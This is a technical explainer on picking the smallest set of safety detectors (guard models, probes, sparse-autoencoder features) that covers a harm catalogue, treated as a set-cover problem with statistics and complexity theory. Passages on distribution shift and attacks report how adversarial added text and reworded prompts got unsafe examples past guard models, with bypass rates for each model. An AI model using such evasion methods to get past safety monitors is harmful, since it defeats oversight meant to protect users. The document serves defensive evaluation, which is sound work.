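That leaves two categories. Seven models flag one and two flag the other, but none flags both. The smallest set for the 35 categories therefore has three models, such as LlamaGuard 2, WildGuard and LLM Guard. Two models aren't enough, because these two categories and one that only LlamaGuard 2 flags form a packing.

A high average recall can also hide low recall in narrow categories. Granite Guardian 3B has a recall of 81.6% on the requests based on the National Center for State Courts, so it would get a 1 at a minimum recall of 80% if this source were a single class. But it reaches 80% in only nine of the source's 18 categories.

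A longer catalogue is therefore more informative, but it leaves fewer test examples in each category. The two categories that LlamaGuard 2 did not cover have only five unsafe requests each. If it had flagged three more of the 370 unsafe requests, one in one of these categories and two in the other, it would have covered all 35 categories alone.

### How many examples does an entry need?

Recall on a test set estimates the recall a detector would have on all texts of that kind, and with few examples the estimate can be far off. A detector that flags one of five examples has a measured recall of 20%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for its true recall runs from about 0.5% to 72%. So in the category where no model got above 20%, the models' true recall may be higher than measured.

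Suppose a developer wants to claim that a detector's recall is at least 95%, and is willing to be wrong 5% of the time. If the detector's true recall is r and the examples are independent, the chance that it flags all n of them is rⁿ. The developer needs enough examples that a detector with a recall below 95% would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time. This means finding the smallest n for which

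0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05.

Since 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051 and 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048, the test needs 59 unsafe examples, and the detector has to flag all of them. Allowing one miss raises the number to 93. A perfect score on 29 examples is enough to support a recall of 90%, and a perfect score on 14 is enough for 80%.

The law categories fall well short of this. Kang and colleagues have ten law requests for each rule, half of them unsafe, so a category with a single rule has five unsafe requests. If a detector flags all five, we can conclude only that its recall is at least about 55%, at the same level of confidence.

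The broad domains have far more examples, but a figure close to the minimum is still uncertain. The code results use 528 unsafe examples of biased code and 367 of insecure code, so Granite Guardian 3B's 54.6% has a standard error of about one point. On law, with 1,000 unsafe requests, the standard error is about 1.4 points. The model missed the minimums of 55% on code and 75% on law by less than these standard errors, so at those minimums chance could have decided whether the smallest set has one model or two.

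Long catalogues make the problem worse because each row is another opportunity for error. If a detector's recall is just under 95% on each of 400 classes, a test with 59 examples per class would still give it a perfect score on about 19 classes by luck. To keep the chance of even one such mistake below 5%, the developer could limit the chance for each class to 5% divided by 400. That raises the requirement to 176 examples per class, or 70,400 in all, and someone has to write or collect them and check that each one is unsafe.

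All of this assumes that the examples are independent. Ten examples that a language model wrote from the same instruction tend to resemble one another, so the developer learns less from them than from ten examples from separate sources.

### Picking the winners

Even if each measurement is fair, choosing the detectors with the best results introduces another error. Suppose all 19 detectors have a true recall of 50% on some class, and the developer tests each on ten examples with a minimum of 70%. A detector flags seven or more with probability

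(120 + 45 + 10 + 1)/1024 ≈ 0.172,

where the four numbers count the ways to flag exactly seven, eight, nine and ten. If the detectors' results are independent, the chance that at least one of the 19 gets a 1 is

1 − (1 − 0.172)¹⁹ ≈ 0.97.

On average, about three of the 19 detectors would wrongly get a 1. With 12 such classes, the chance that every row has at least one 1 is about 71%. A covering set would then appear to exist, even though no detector actually reaches the minimum on any class.

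Real detectors are rarely independent, because they are all run on the same examples, and an example that is easy for one is often easy for the others. This makes a false 1 somewhere in the row less likely, but each detector with these numbers still has a 17% chance of a false 1.

Searching for the smallest set adds to the problem. The search favours detectors that seem to cover many classes, and a detector can seem broad because of chance results in several rows. A smallest set also usually relies on a single detector for some classes, without the overlap that often lets a larger set tolerate one false 1.

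The remedy is to test the chosen set on examples that weren't used to choose it. This takes much less work than filling in the whole table again, because the developer has to run only the two or three chosen detectors. The developer can also measure the recall of the set as a whole, which can't be read from the firing table. If the set fails on some class and the developer uses the new results to choose another set, that set has to be tested on new examples again.

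Using 100 examples per detector instead of ten also helps, because the chance that any of the 19 reaches 70% by luck falls below one in a thousand.

### Different texts, different tables

So far the errors have come from testing on too few texts. A detector may also face kinds of text that the test didn't include, and then more examples of the old kinds don't help.

The finance and law figures in the table above come from requests alone. Kang and colleagues also tested the guard models on conversations that pair these requests with a language model's answers, excluding refusals. The conversations are the more relevant test for a developer who wants to catch unsafe output. WildGuard's results hardly change on them, but Granite Guardian 3B, which appears in most of the covering sets above, does much worse. Its recall falls from 75–88% to 7–15% in finance and from 60–82% to 0–6% in law, depending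 on the source.

If we fill in the finance and law rows with the average recall on conversations, WildGuard still covers all 12 domains alone at 50%, but the two versions of Granite Guardian no longer do. Aegis Defensive, which previously failed on law, now covers all 12 alone at both 50% and 55%, though it also flags about half of the harmless conversations. The smallest set drawn from these 19 models therefore depends on whether the developer shows them the answer as well as the request.

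Guard models can also do better on conversations than on single requests. In code and cybersecurity, Kang and colleagues found that most of the models they compared had higher F1 scores on conversations, and they suggest that the added context makes the danger easier to recognise. Developers therefore need to test each model on text in the form it will receive in use.

Some entries may be wrong. Aegis Defensive has a recall of 1.9% on finance conversations based on documents from the Bank for International Settlements, but 75–83% on those based on the other four finance sources. In the cybersecurity results for requests, each of the 19 models has the same figures for phishing as for misuse of code interpreters, to three decimal places, although the two sets have different numbers of examples. It looks as if one set of figures was copied over the other. Such errors are easy to miss among hundreds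 of entries, and a single one can make a detector look forced or useless.

People who want to get past a detector also change their wording. Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, trained a small classifier to sort prompts into 13 kinds of risk and a "safe" class, using only plainly worded prompts from WildGuardMix, a public collection. Its accuracy fell from 0.785 on 8,584 plain test prompts to 0.591 on 6,404 that had been reworded to hide their purpose. A guard model trained on reworded prompts as well would probably lose less. Accuracy also differs from recall here, because putting an unsafe prompt in the wrong risk class counts as an error even though a yes-or-no detector would have caught it.

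Kang and colleagues' own attacks test guard models more directly. They took unsafe examples that five leading models had all flagged and added text designed to change the models' verdicts, using the models' replies to improve it. On average across the domains, the attacks got 20% of the examples past WildGuard, 65% past LLM Guard, 68% past Aegis Defensive, 78% past MDJudge 2 and 93% past Granite Guardian 5B. WildGuard is clearly a better choice than Granite Guardian 5B under attack, although the two look interchangeable in the firing table at a minimum of 50%, where each covers all 12 domains. The five models did not include Granite Guardian 3B or LlamaGuard 2, the pair chosen from the table at minimums of 75% and 80%.

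Even for familiar kinds of text, testing a classifier on examples reveals little about how it handles inputs between them. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and recorded the activations just before the verdict for 10,000 harmful examples. They treated each example's activations as a point and drew a tightly fitting box around the points, with one dimension per activation. For all three classifiers, they proved that the box contains points the classifier would label "safe". This is weaker than finding a harmful text that gets through, because a point in the box may not correspond to any text. But it means that good test scores did not rule out gaps close to known harmful examples.

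They also modelled the harmful examples as clusters and calculated how much of them each classifier could be certified to catch. For the classifier built on BERT, a small language model, the figure was 55% at the score threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms. It rose to 100% when they lowered the threshold until the classifier caught every harmful example in their evaluation set. A developer who changes a detector's threshold after filling in the table therefore has to remeasure that detector's column.

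### Why published scores rarely fill a table

POLY-GUARD dates from 2025, and its 19 models do not include newer ones such as Qwen3Guard. More recent scores exist, but a developer can't always turn them into a firing table. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares its own guard model with more than a dozen others, but gives one F1 score for each test set, with no breakdown by class.

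An F1 score doesn't determine recall even for the test set as a whole. It is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe. An F1 of 80% can come from a detector that catches 67% of unsafe texts and never flags a harmless one, or from a detector that catches all unsafe texts but is wrong about a third of the texts it flags. With a minimum recall of 80%, the first detector gets a 0 and the second a 1.

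The scores also depend heavily on where the training data came from. Islam and colleagues trained versions of their model on different collections. The version trained on WildGuardMix had an F1 of 88.9% on that collection's test set and 69.3% on ToxicChat, while the version trained on ToxicChat scored 83.7% on ToxicChat and 73.8% on WildGuardMix. A developer whose users write differently from those in both collections can't tell from these figures which version would do better, and has to test both on examples from their own service.

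## Why is finding the smallest set NP-hard, and what does that rule out?

Three simple rules solved every version of the POLY-GUARD table without any search. If they worked on every table, they would also give a fast method for many other problems for which nobody has found one. The proof needs only tables in which exactly two detectors fire on each class.

### From a graph to a firing table

A graph consists of points, called vertices, and lines, called edges, that each join two vertices. A vertex cover is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. For example, if the edges are corridors and the vertices are the junctions where they meet, guards posted at every junction in a vertex cover can together watch every corridor. The vertex cover problem is to decide whether a graph has a vertex cover of at most k vertices.

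Wayne (2005), in *Intractability I*, a set of lecture slides, shows how to turn this problem into set cover. In terms of detectors, the steps are:

1. Make one detector for each vertex.
2. Make one class for each edge.
3. Let a detector fire on a class if its vertex is an end of that edge.
4. Keep the same limit k.

Every edge has two ends, so every row of the table has exactly two 1s. If the graph has a vertex cover of k vertices, each edge has an end among them, so at least one of the k matching detectors fires on each class. Conversely, if k detectors cover every class, each edge has an end among the k matching vertices. The graph therefore has a vertex cover of k vertices exactly when the table has a covering set of k detectors. The conversion is quick because the table stays small. For example, a graph with 100 vertices and 1,000 edges gives a table with 100,000 entries.

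A polynomial-time method for finding smallest covering sets would therefore also solve vertex cover in polynomial time. Wayne warns that beginners often get the direction of such arguments wrong. Turning vertex cover into set cover shows that set cover is at least as hard. The reverse, turning set cover into some hard problem, would not show that set cover is hard, because easy problems can also be rewritten as instances of hard ones.

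Vertex cover is hard because a fast method for it would solve 3SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of conditions that each have three true-or-false options. For each condition, we draw three vertices, one per option, and join them in a triangle. Then we join any two vertices whose options contradict each other, such as "x is true" and "x is false".

A vertex cover needs at least two corners of each triangle, so with m conditions it has at least 2m vertices. If it has exactly 2m, it leaves out one corner of each triangle. No two left-out corners contradict each other, because the edge between them would then have neither end in the cover. Making the left-out options true therefore satisfies every condition. Conversely, if some choice satisfies every condition, leaving out one true option from each triangle gives a cover of 2m vertices. A 3SAT problem with 100 conditions becomes a table with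 300 detectors, and it has a solution exactly when 200 of those detectors are enough to flag every class.

Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a polynomial-time conversion turns any question in NP into a satisfiability problem. Leonid Levin arrived at the same concept independently. Richard Karp's *Reducibility among Combinatorial Problems* (1972) was the first paper to show how widely the idea applies, according to Johnson's *A Brief History of NP-Completeness, 1954–2012*. Karp listed 21 problems, including vertex cover (as "node cover") and set cover, and proved that either all of them have a polynomial-time method or none does.

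### The five-vertex ring

A ring of five vertices is enough to defeat the three rules. If we call the vertices V, W, X, Y and Z, the conversion gives this table:

| Class | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each class has two detectors that flag it, so no detector is forced. No row contains another row and no column contains another column, so we can't delete any row or column. The same is true of a graph of any size if every vertex has at least two edges and no two edges join the same pair of vertices.

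The smallest covering set has three detectors. Each detector fires on two classes, so two detectors cover at most four of the five. The set {V, X, Y} covers all five.

Without this argument, a program would have to guess. Class 1 needs V or W, so the program tries each. V catches classes 1 and 5. W is then useful only for class 2, which X also catches, and Z only for class 4, which Y also catches. The rules therefore delete W and Z, which forces X and Y and gives {V, X, Y}. Trying W instead leads to {W, Y, Z} in the same way. Both guesses end with three detectors, so three is the minimum.

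The ring is easy to solve because the program needs only one guess. In a large graph with many crossing edges, the rules may remove little after each guess, so the program has to guess again. Each further guess can double the number of cases.

### What follows if P is not equal to NP

P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Because set cover is NP-hard, a polynomial-time algorithm for it would put every problem in NP into P. Most researchers expect that P and NP differ, but as of December 2026 nobody had proved or disproved it.

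If P and NP differ, no method finds the smallest covering set in polynomial time on every table. A method can still be fast and right on most tables, but it must be slow or wrong on some. Trying every subset always finds the smallest set, but it is slow when the pool of detectors is large.

A proof that P ≠ NP would not tell us how slow the best method must be. Nederlof (2026), in *An Invitation to "Fine-grained Complexity of NP-Complete Problems"*, notes that the worst-case time would have to grow faster than every polynomial. That leaves a wide range of possible running times, including n^(log₂ n) and 2ⁿ steps for n detectors. With 100 detectors, n^(log₂ n) is about 20 trillion steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in under six hours. The same computer would need about 40 trillion years for 2ⁿ steps.

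The theory of NP concerns yes-or-no questions, while a developer wants a set of detectors. Wayne shows for vertex cover that a fast way to answer the yes-or-no question also gives a fast way to find the set, and the same argument works here. Suppose a program could quickly determine whether a table has a covering set of at most k detectors. For a pool of 19 that covers every class, five questions are enough to find the smallest size, because each answer halves the range. Then, for each detector in turn, we delete the classes it fires on and ask whether one detector fewer can cover the rest. If so, we keep the detector and continue with the smaller table. We find the set after at most 19 more questions.

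### What NP-hardness leaves open

NP-hardness implies nothing about any one table. No individual table is NP-hard, because for each one there is a one-line program that immediately prints the smallest covering set, though we may not know which program it is.

The hardness result applies only when both the pool of detectors and the catalogue of classes can grow without limit. If a developer never has more than 19 detectors, trying every subset takes polynomial time, proportional to the number of classes.

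Tables with a special structure can be easy to solve at any size. Suppose the pool consists of probes and guard models, and exactly one probe and one guard model fire on each class. The corresponding graph is bipartite, meaning its vertices form two groups and every edge joins one group to the other. Wayne lists vertex cover on bipartite graphs among the problems with polynomial-time methods. By a theorem Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931, the smallest covering set then has exactly as many detectors as the largest packing has classes. The five-vertex ring isn't bipartite, because two groups can't alternate around an odd number of vertices, and its largest packing has only two classes.

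Real tables are unlikely to have exactly this structure, but they may have other structures that help. In the POLY-GUARD table, a few broad models fire on most of the domains, so the rules can delete many of the other models. In tables that come from hard graphs, by contrast, no detector makes another redundant.

Theory offers little help in judging whether typical tables are easy. Karp (2010), in *Reducibility Among Combinatorial Problems*, a new introduction to the 1972 paper, recalls trying in the mid-1970s to explain why simple methods so often come close to the best answer on NP-hard problems by analysing problems drawn at random from simple distributions. The mathematics worked, but there was no way to show that random problems resemble those that arise in practice. Karp concluded that the success of many such methods "remains a mystery". Anyone who filled a firing table with random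 0s and 1s to predict how long a real one takes to solve would face the same difficulty. It is quicker to run a solver on the real table.

The NP-hardness result applies only to finding the smallest set. Separate hardness theorems address how close a fast method can come to the minimum size.

### Checking that a set covers, and proving that none is smaller

Checking that a set of detectors covers every class only requires reading its columns, so someone who doubts the result can repeat the check without knowing how the developer found the set.

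Suppose a solver reports that ten detectors cover every class and that nine can't. We can verify the first claim by checking the ten detectors it lists, but that doesn't prove that no smaller set exists. The second claim is true only if every set of nine misses at least one class, and a pool of 100 detectors contains about 1.9 trillion such sets.

Sometimes a short proof shows that no smaller set is enough. A packing of ten classes would show that ten detectors are necessary, and so would a set of class weights with a total above nine. In the five-vertex ring, giving each class a weight of ½ gives a total of 2.5, which proves that two detectors aren't enough. Karp credits the mathematician Jack Edmonds with stressing theorems in which a maximum equals a minimum, as a way to verify quickly that a solution is the best possible. Karp adds that this emphasis anticipated Cook's definition of NP.

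But weights don't always give a high enough bound, as the earlier table with four detectors and six classes showed. If every table had a short, quickly checkable proof that no smaller set exists, every question in NP would have short proofs of "no" as well as of "yes". That would mean NP = coNP, which most mathematicians doubt. A developer who wants to verify that a set is the smallest may need a long record of the solver's search or a second solver.

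Checking a proposed set of detectors is easy only when the table of detectors and classes is written out. Suppose a catalogue defines its classes by combining 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether the text contains code or asks for a quantity. That gives about a billion classes. The developer might describe each detector by a short rule, for example that it fires whenever features 3 and 7 are both present. Checking that a set of detectors covers every class then means ruling out any combination of features that they all miss, which is itself a hard problem. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* (2026) cites proofs by Schaefer and Umans that this "succinct" version of set cover is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?", and most researchers believe it is larger than NP. Published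 catalogues have at most a few hundred classes, so their tables are short enough to write out.

### Does it help to know that the answer is small?

The covering sets for POLY-GUARD had at most three models. If a developer expects to need only a few detectors, the search should probably be easier, even in a large pool.

When exactly two detectors flag each class, we can check whether k detectors are enough by examining at most 2ᵏ cases. We pick an uncovered class, try each of its two detectors in turn, and repeat, stopping after k choices. With k = 10, there are at most 1,024 cases whether the pool has 100 detectors or a million, although each case takes longer to process in a larger table. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT, if some method solves it in time f(k) · Nᶜ, where N is the size of the input, f is any computable function and c is a constant that doesn't depend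 on k.

The same procedure works if at most d detectors fire on each class, but it may then have to check up to dᵏ cases. If there is no limit on d, the obvious method is to try every set of k detectors. A pool of 100 detectors has 161,700 sets of three and about 17 trillion sets of ten. If the pool grows to 1,000, the number of sets of three grows by a factor of about a thousand, and the number of sets of ten by a factor of about 15 billion. For any fixed k the time is polynomial, but the exponent grows with k, so this method doesn't show that the problem is in FPT.

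There is good reason to think that set cover and hitting set, with k as the number of detectors allowed, are not in FPT, the class of problems solvable in time bounded by some function of k times a polynomial in the input size. FPT is the first in a series of classes, followed by W[1] and W[2], each containing the one before. The standard problem for W[1] is clique, the search for k vertices in a graph that all have edges to one another. Set cover and hitting set are W[2]-complete, which means that they belong to W[2] and that every problem in W[2] can be converted into them while keeping the new k below some function of the old one. If set cover were in FPT, everything in W[2] would be too, including clique. *Planning Width Is Hard to Approximate Even Given the Unique Optimal Plan* traces the hardness of hitting set in this sense to a 2013 textbook by Downey and Fellows and a 2006 paper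 by Jianer Chen and three co-authors.

Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, describes the conjecture that FPT and W[1] differ as the counterpart of P ≠ NP for problems with a parameter such as k. The 2006 paper also showed that, if this conjecture holds, no method can run in time f(k) · r^o(k) with r detectors in the pool, ignoring factors polynomial in the size of the table. Here o(k) stands for any quantity whose ratio to k shrinks to zero as k grows. The exponent on the size of the pool must therefore grow in proportion to k, as it does when we try every set of k detectors.

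If three detectors are enough, a developer can still find them by trying every combination, because a computer can quickly check all 161,700 sets of three in a pool of 100. The hardness theorem matters when the smallest set has ten or twenty detectors and the pool has hundreds, and even then only in the worst case.

### The end of the exponential time hypothesis

P ≠ NP would leave open how fast the best method can be, so theorists long relied on a stronger conjecture, the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. Under ETH, 3SAT with n variables takes time exponential in n in the worst case. The strong exponential time hypothesis concerns conditions with more than three options and implies that, as the number of options grows, no method does much better than trying all 2ⁿ combinations. In January 2026, Nederlof called the strong version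 "by now a well-accepted hypothesis".

Both are false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that solves 3SAT, and the versions with any fixed number of options, in less than exponential time. Anthropic independently reached the same result for 3SAT. According to its paper *A 2^{o(n)} Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model had found the core of Anthropic's algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both results have proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass published an 18-page proof, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH* as elementary and self-contained.

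The saving is real but tiny. Brunner and colleagues give the running time of both companies' algorithms as

2^O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

where the O hides a constant factor. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is why the hypothesis fails, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If we take logarithms to base 2 and set the hidden constant to 1, the fraction equals 1 at n = 65,536, so at that size the exponent is n and the formula promises no improvement on trying every combination. It doesn't fall to one half until n reaches 2²⁵⁶, a number with 78 digits.

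The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs before it saves any time. Using the settings in OpenAI's paper, Szeider shows in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the version achieving the stated running time is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (the conditions in the formula). That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store an input of that size. The simpler version in the main text starts to save time only when the number of variables reaches 2 to the power of ten billion. Szeider also checked the formal statement behind OpenAI's Lean proof and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still below exponential.

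The refutation therefore doesn't speed up the search for detectors. What it changes is the list of things theorists can prove about that search.

### Which limits on covering problems survive

Many published lower bounds show that a problem can't be solved faster than a given running time if the exponential time hypothesis (ETH) holds. If ETH is false, these proofs don't establish the bounds, although the bounds may still be true.

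Tables with two detectors per class can also be solved in time 2^o(n), where n is the number of detectors. If ETH had held, it would have ruled this out, because it implies that vertex cover on n vertices needs exponential time. The method writes the problem as a formula in which each detector has a variable that is true if the developer chooses it. Each class becomes a condition that at least one of its two detectors is chosen. Chen and colleagues show how to write the limit of k detectors as further conditions, using a number of extra variables proportional to n. OpenAI's algorithm then solves the formula in time 2^o(n). The same argument works whenever the number of detectors that fire on any one class stays below a fixed limit.

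A weaker bound may still hold for these tables. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older conjecture, the satisfiability hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt put forward in 1990. If it is true, no method solves vertex cover in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above 0. This allows an exponent of n/log n but not one of n^0.99. For most purposes, this bound is only slightly weaker than the one it would replace.

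The new algorithms don't cover conditions of unlimited length, so tables with no limit on the number of detectors per class need a separate argument. Take a satisfiability problem with n variables and any number of options per condition. For each variable we make two detectors, "true" and "false", and a class on which only these two fire. For each condition we make a class on which the detectors for its options fire. A covering set needs at least one detector from each pair, so it has at least n. If it has exactly n, it picks one value for each variable, and those values satisfy every condition. A method that solved covering problems with r detectors in time 2^o(r) would therefore solve this satisfiability problem in time 2^o(n). Molter derives from earlier work by Liming Cai and David Juedes that no such method exists if FPT ≠ W[1]. This result only rules out methods for which we can calculate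 how large the input must be before a given saving appears.

A similar limit applies when running time is measured by the number of classes, m. Molter uses a construction by Lin that starts from a version of the clique problem in which n vertices are divided into k groups and the clique must have one vertex from each. It produces a set cover problem with k(k−1)² · ⌈log₂ n⌉ elements and one set for each edge. In a firing table, the elements become classes and the sets become detectors, so the table has few classes and many detectors. Suppose a method could solve tables with m classes in time 2^(m/j), for any j we choose, once m is large enough. With j = k(k−1)², the time would be at most 2n, and clique would be in FPT. So if FPT ≠ W[1], no method runs in time 2^o(m), with the same proviso as before.

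A result by Mary that appeared in October 2026 lost its basis within weeks. It concerns the largest irreducible covering set, which is the worst outcome a developer could get by dropping redundant detectors one at a time. If ETH held, deciding whether a table has an irreducible covering set of at least k detectors would take time in which the exponent on the table's size grows with k, even if we measured size by the number of classes alone. The proof turns any faster method into algorithms that solve 3SAT in time 2^(εn) for every ε above 0. Such algorithms would have contradicted ETH, but they are now known to exist, so the proof no longer rules out a faster method.

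The table below lists the running times that theorists have ruled out assuming ETH, omitting factors polynomial in the input size.

| Problem | Ruled out if ETH held | Since October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two detectors per class, n detectors in all | 2^o(n) | achievable; 2^(n^(1−ε)) ruled out if the satisfiability hypothesis holds |
| Any table with r detectors | 2^o(r) | ruled out if FPT ≠ W[1], with the proviso above |
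| Any table with m classes | 2^o(m) | ruled out if FPT ≠ W[1], with the proviso above |
| At most k detectors from a pool of r | f(k) · r^o(k) | ruled out if FPT ≠ W[1], for computable bounds |
| Irreducible covering set of at least k detectors | r^f(k) | proof no longer works |

FPT ≠ W[1] is also unproved. ETH implies it, but the reverse implication isn't known, so it could be true even if ETH is false. Recent refutations are a reason for caution about all such conjectures. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes that a third long-standing conjecture, about 3SUM (the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero), was refuted in the same few weeks. In response, the paper looks for lower bounds that need no hypothesis.

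The proof that finding the smallest covering set is NP-hard doesn't depend on ETH or any other conjecture. It converts 3SAT to vertex cover, and vertex cover to set cover. We need the conjecture P ≠ NP only to conclude that no polynomial-time method exists. The new algorithms don't contradict that conjecture, because their running time still grows faster than every polynomial. Even a proof that P = NP might not help a developer if the resulting method had constants as large as those in Szeider's calculation.

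## How large a table can be solved exactly?

How long an exact search takes depends mainly on the number of detectors or classes in the firing table, whichever is smaller. If either number is small, a computer can find the smallest covering set however large the other is. The search gets hard when there are many of both and the smallest set has around ten detectors or more. Solvers often finish such tables within minutes, but they failed to finish some random tables with only 100 detectors within an hour.

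### Few detectors or few classes

A pool of 19 detectors has 524,288 subsets, however many classes the catalogue has. More classes only make each subset slower to check. A program can store each detector's column as a string of bits and find which classes a subset covers by combining one detector's string with the saved result for the rest of the subset. With 400 classes, each string fills seven 64-bit words, so the whole search takes about 3.7 million operations, which a laptop can do in milliseconds. Each extra detector doubles the work. At a billion subsets a second, 40 detectors take 18 minutes, 50 take 13 days and 60 take more than 36 years.

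If the catalogue is the short side, the program can work through sets of classes instead. Let f(S) be the fewest detectors that cover a set of classes S, and let C_j be the classes on which detector j fires. Then f(∅) = 0, and for any other S

f(S) = 1 + min f(S \ C_j),

where S \ C_j is what remains of S without the classes in C_j, and the minimum is over the detectors that fire on the lowest-numbered class in S. Any set that covers S has to contain one of those detectors, and its other members have to cover the rest. Solving a problem this way, by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones, is called dynamic programming.

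In the six-class example, the first class is weapons instructions, on which A and C fire. Choosing A leaves classes 4, 5 and 6, and choosing C leaves classes 3 and 6, so

f({1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6}) = 1 + min(f({4, 5, 6}), f({3, 6})).

B alone covers classes 4, 5 and 6, so the first value is 1. No detector fires on both classes 3 and 6, so the second value is 2. The minimum comes from choosing A and then B, so these two detectors form the smallest covering set.

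With 14 classes there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 sets of classes, so finding the smallest set of detectors from a pool of 200 takes at most 3.3 million steps. *Finding Large Set Covers Faster via the Representation Method* (2016) describes the method as folklore. Memory usually runs out first. A catalogue of 30 classes has about a billion sets, which still fit in an ordinary computer's memory, but the 44 classes of SORRY-Bench have 17.6 trillion, which do not.

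The program often uses only a few of these, just five of the 64 sets of classes in the example. Each set it uses contains the classes that some group of detectors leaves uncovered, so there can't be more such sets than there are groups of detectors in the pool. The same recurrence is therefore fast if the table has either few classes or few detectors.

A short catalogue also limits how many detectors are worth considering. We can delete a detector whenever another one still in the table catches all of its classes, and repeat until no column contains another. Sperner's theorem (1928) implies that a table with 14 rows then has at most 3,432 columns, even if the pool started with a million detectors.

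For very large pools, there is a method whose main cost doesn't depend on the number of detectors at all. Nederlof presents it as a way to solve set cover with m elements in time 2ᵐ, ignoring polynomial factors. Let z(X) be the number of detectors that fire only on classes in X. Then z(X)ᵏ counts the ordered lists of k detectors, repeats allowed, that fire on nothing outside X. Adding and subtracting these counts leaves the lists that cover all m classes:

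number of covering lists = Σ (−1)^(m−|X|) · z(X)ᵏ,

where the sum runs over all sets of classes X. In the earlier table with detectors P, Q and R, which each fire on a different pair of three classes, k = 1 gives 3 − 3 = 0 and k = 2 gives 9 − 3 = 6. So one detector isn't enough but two are, and the six lists are the three possible pairs in either order. With 14 classes, a program can compute every z(X) with about 115,000 additions after reading the columns once.

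Theorists have found only slightly faster methods for the worst case. Alman, Li and Pratt (2026), in *An algorithm for k-set cover*, consider pools in which no detector fires on more than b classes. For m classes, their method takes time

2^((1 − 1/b + O(b^(−3/2)))·m).

The saving shrinks as the detectors get broader. The set cover conjecture, still open in August 2026, is that no fixed base below 2 works for every b.

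### When the smallest set has few members

If a table has many classes and many detectors, the size of the smallest covering set matters. As a rough guide, suppose there are 400 classes and 200 detectors, and a fair coin toss decides whether each detector flags each class. A given set of k detectors then covers every class with probability (1 − 2⁻ᵏ)⁴⁰⁰. There are about 65 million sets of four detectors and 2.5 billion sets of five. The expected number of sets that cover every class is 0.0004 for sets of four and 7,700 for sets of five, so the smallest covering set very probably has five detectors.

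To prove that the smallest working set for a particular table has five detectors, a program has to rule out all 65 million sets of four, which takes about a second, and then find one set of five that works. Checking all 2.5 billion sets of five would take less than a minute. But if the smallest working set had ten detectors, there would be 22 million billion sets of that size, and checking them all at a billion a second would take 260 days.

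The branching method described earlier, which tries each detector that fires on an uncovered class, can avoid most of these candidates. If at most d detectors fire on each class, it explores at most dᵏ branches. For k = 5, that limit is 243 when d is 3 and 759,375 when d is 15. In the coin-toss table, about 100 detectors fire on each class, which raises the limit to about ten billion, so branching alone is no better there than trying every set of five.

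The program can also avoid examining the same set twice. After trying the first detector for a class, it can exclude that detector while trying the second, which leaves fewer options for other classes. With further refinements of this kind, *Faster parameterized algorithm for 3-Hitting Set* (2025) reaches the earlier bound of about 2.04ᵏ for d = 3, and (d − 1 + 0.0409)ᵏ for larger d. With three detectors per class and k = 20, the bound falls from 3.5 billion branches to 1.6 million.

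When d is small, we can shrink the table a lot before the search starts. Suppose d = 2, with a different pair of detectors firing on each class, and the set can have at most k detectors. Any detector that fires on more than k classes must be in the set, because leaving it out would mean including the other detector for each of those classes, which is more than k detectors. Once we have chosen these, each remaining detector fires on at most k classes, so k detectors can't be enough if more than k² classes are still uncovered. For general d, *A Near-Linear Element-Kernel for d-Hitting Set* (2026) cites a method that reduces any table to about kᵈ⁻¹ detectors and kᵈ classes, times a constant that depends on d. The original number of detectors then has little effect on the search.

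### How large could a pool of detectors get?

Guard models take a lot of work to train, so a developer is unlikely to have more than a few dozen. Probes take much less work to train. For a model with 80 layers, one probe per layer gives 80 detectors, and one per layer for each of SORRY-Bench's 44 classes gives 3,520.

Sparse autoencoders can provide even more. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature can serve as a detector that flags a text when the feature is strongly active. Suppose the list has 16,384 features. The simple methods then need roughly this many steps, assuming for the last three rows that the smallest set has five detectors:

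| Classes | Pool | Method | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 19 guard models | try every subset | 524,288 |
| 14 | 200 detectors | dynamic programming | 3.3 million |
| 14 | 16,384 features | dynamic programming | 268 million |
| 44 | 80 probes | try every set of five | 24 million |
| 44 | 3,520 probes | try every set of five | 4.5 million billion |
| 44 | 16,384 features | try every set of five | 9.8 billion billion |

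At a billion steps a second, the first four take less than a second. The fifth takes 52 days and the last about 300 years.

The smallest covering set can be easy to find even in a large pool of probes. If each of the 3,520 probes fires only on the class the developer trained it for, the smallest covering set has 44 probes, one for each class, and any of the 80 probes trained for a class will do. A search is needed only if many probes also fire on other classes.

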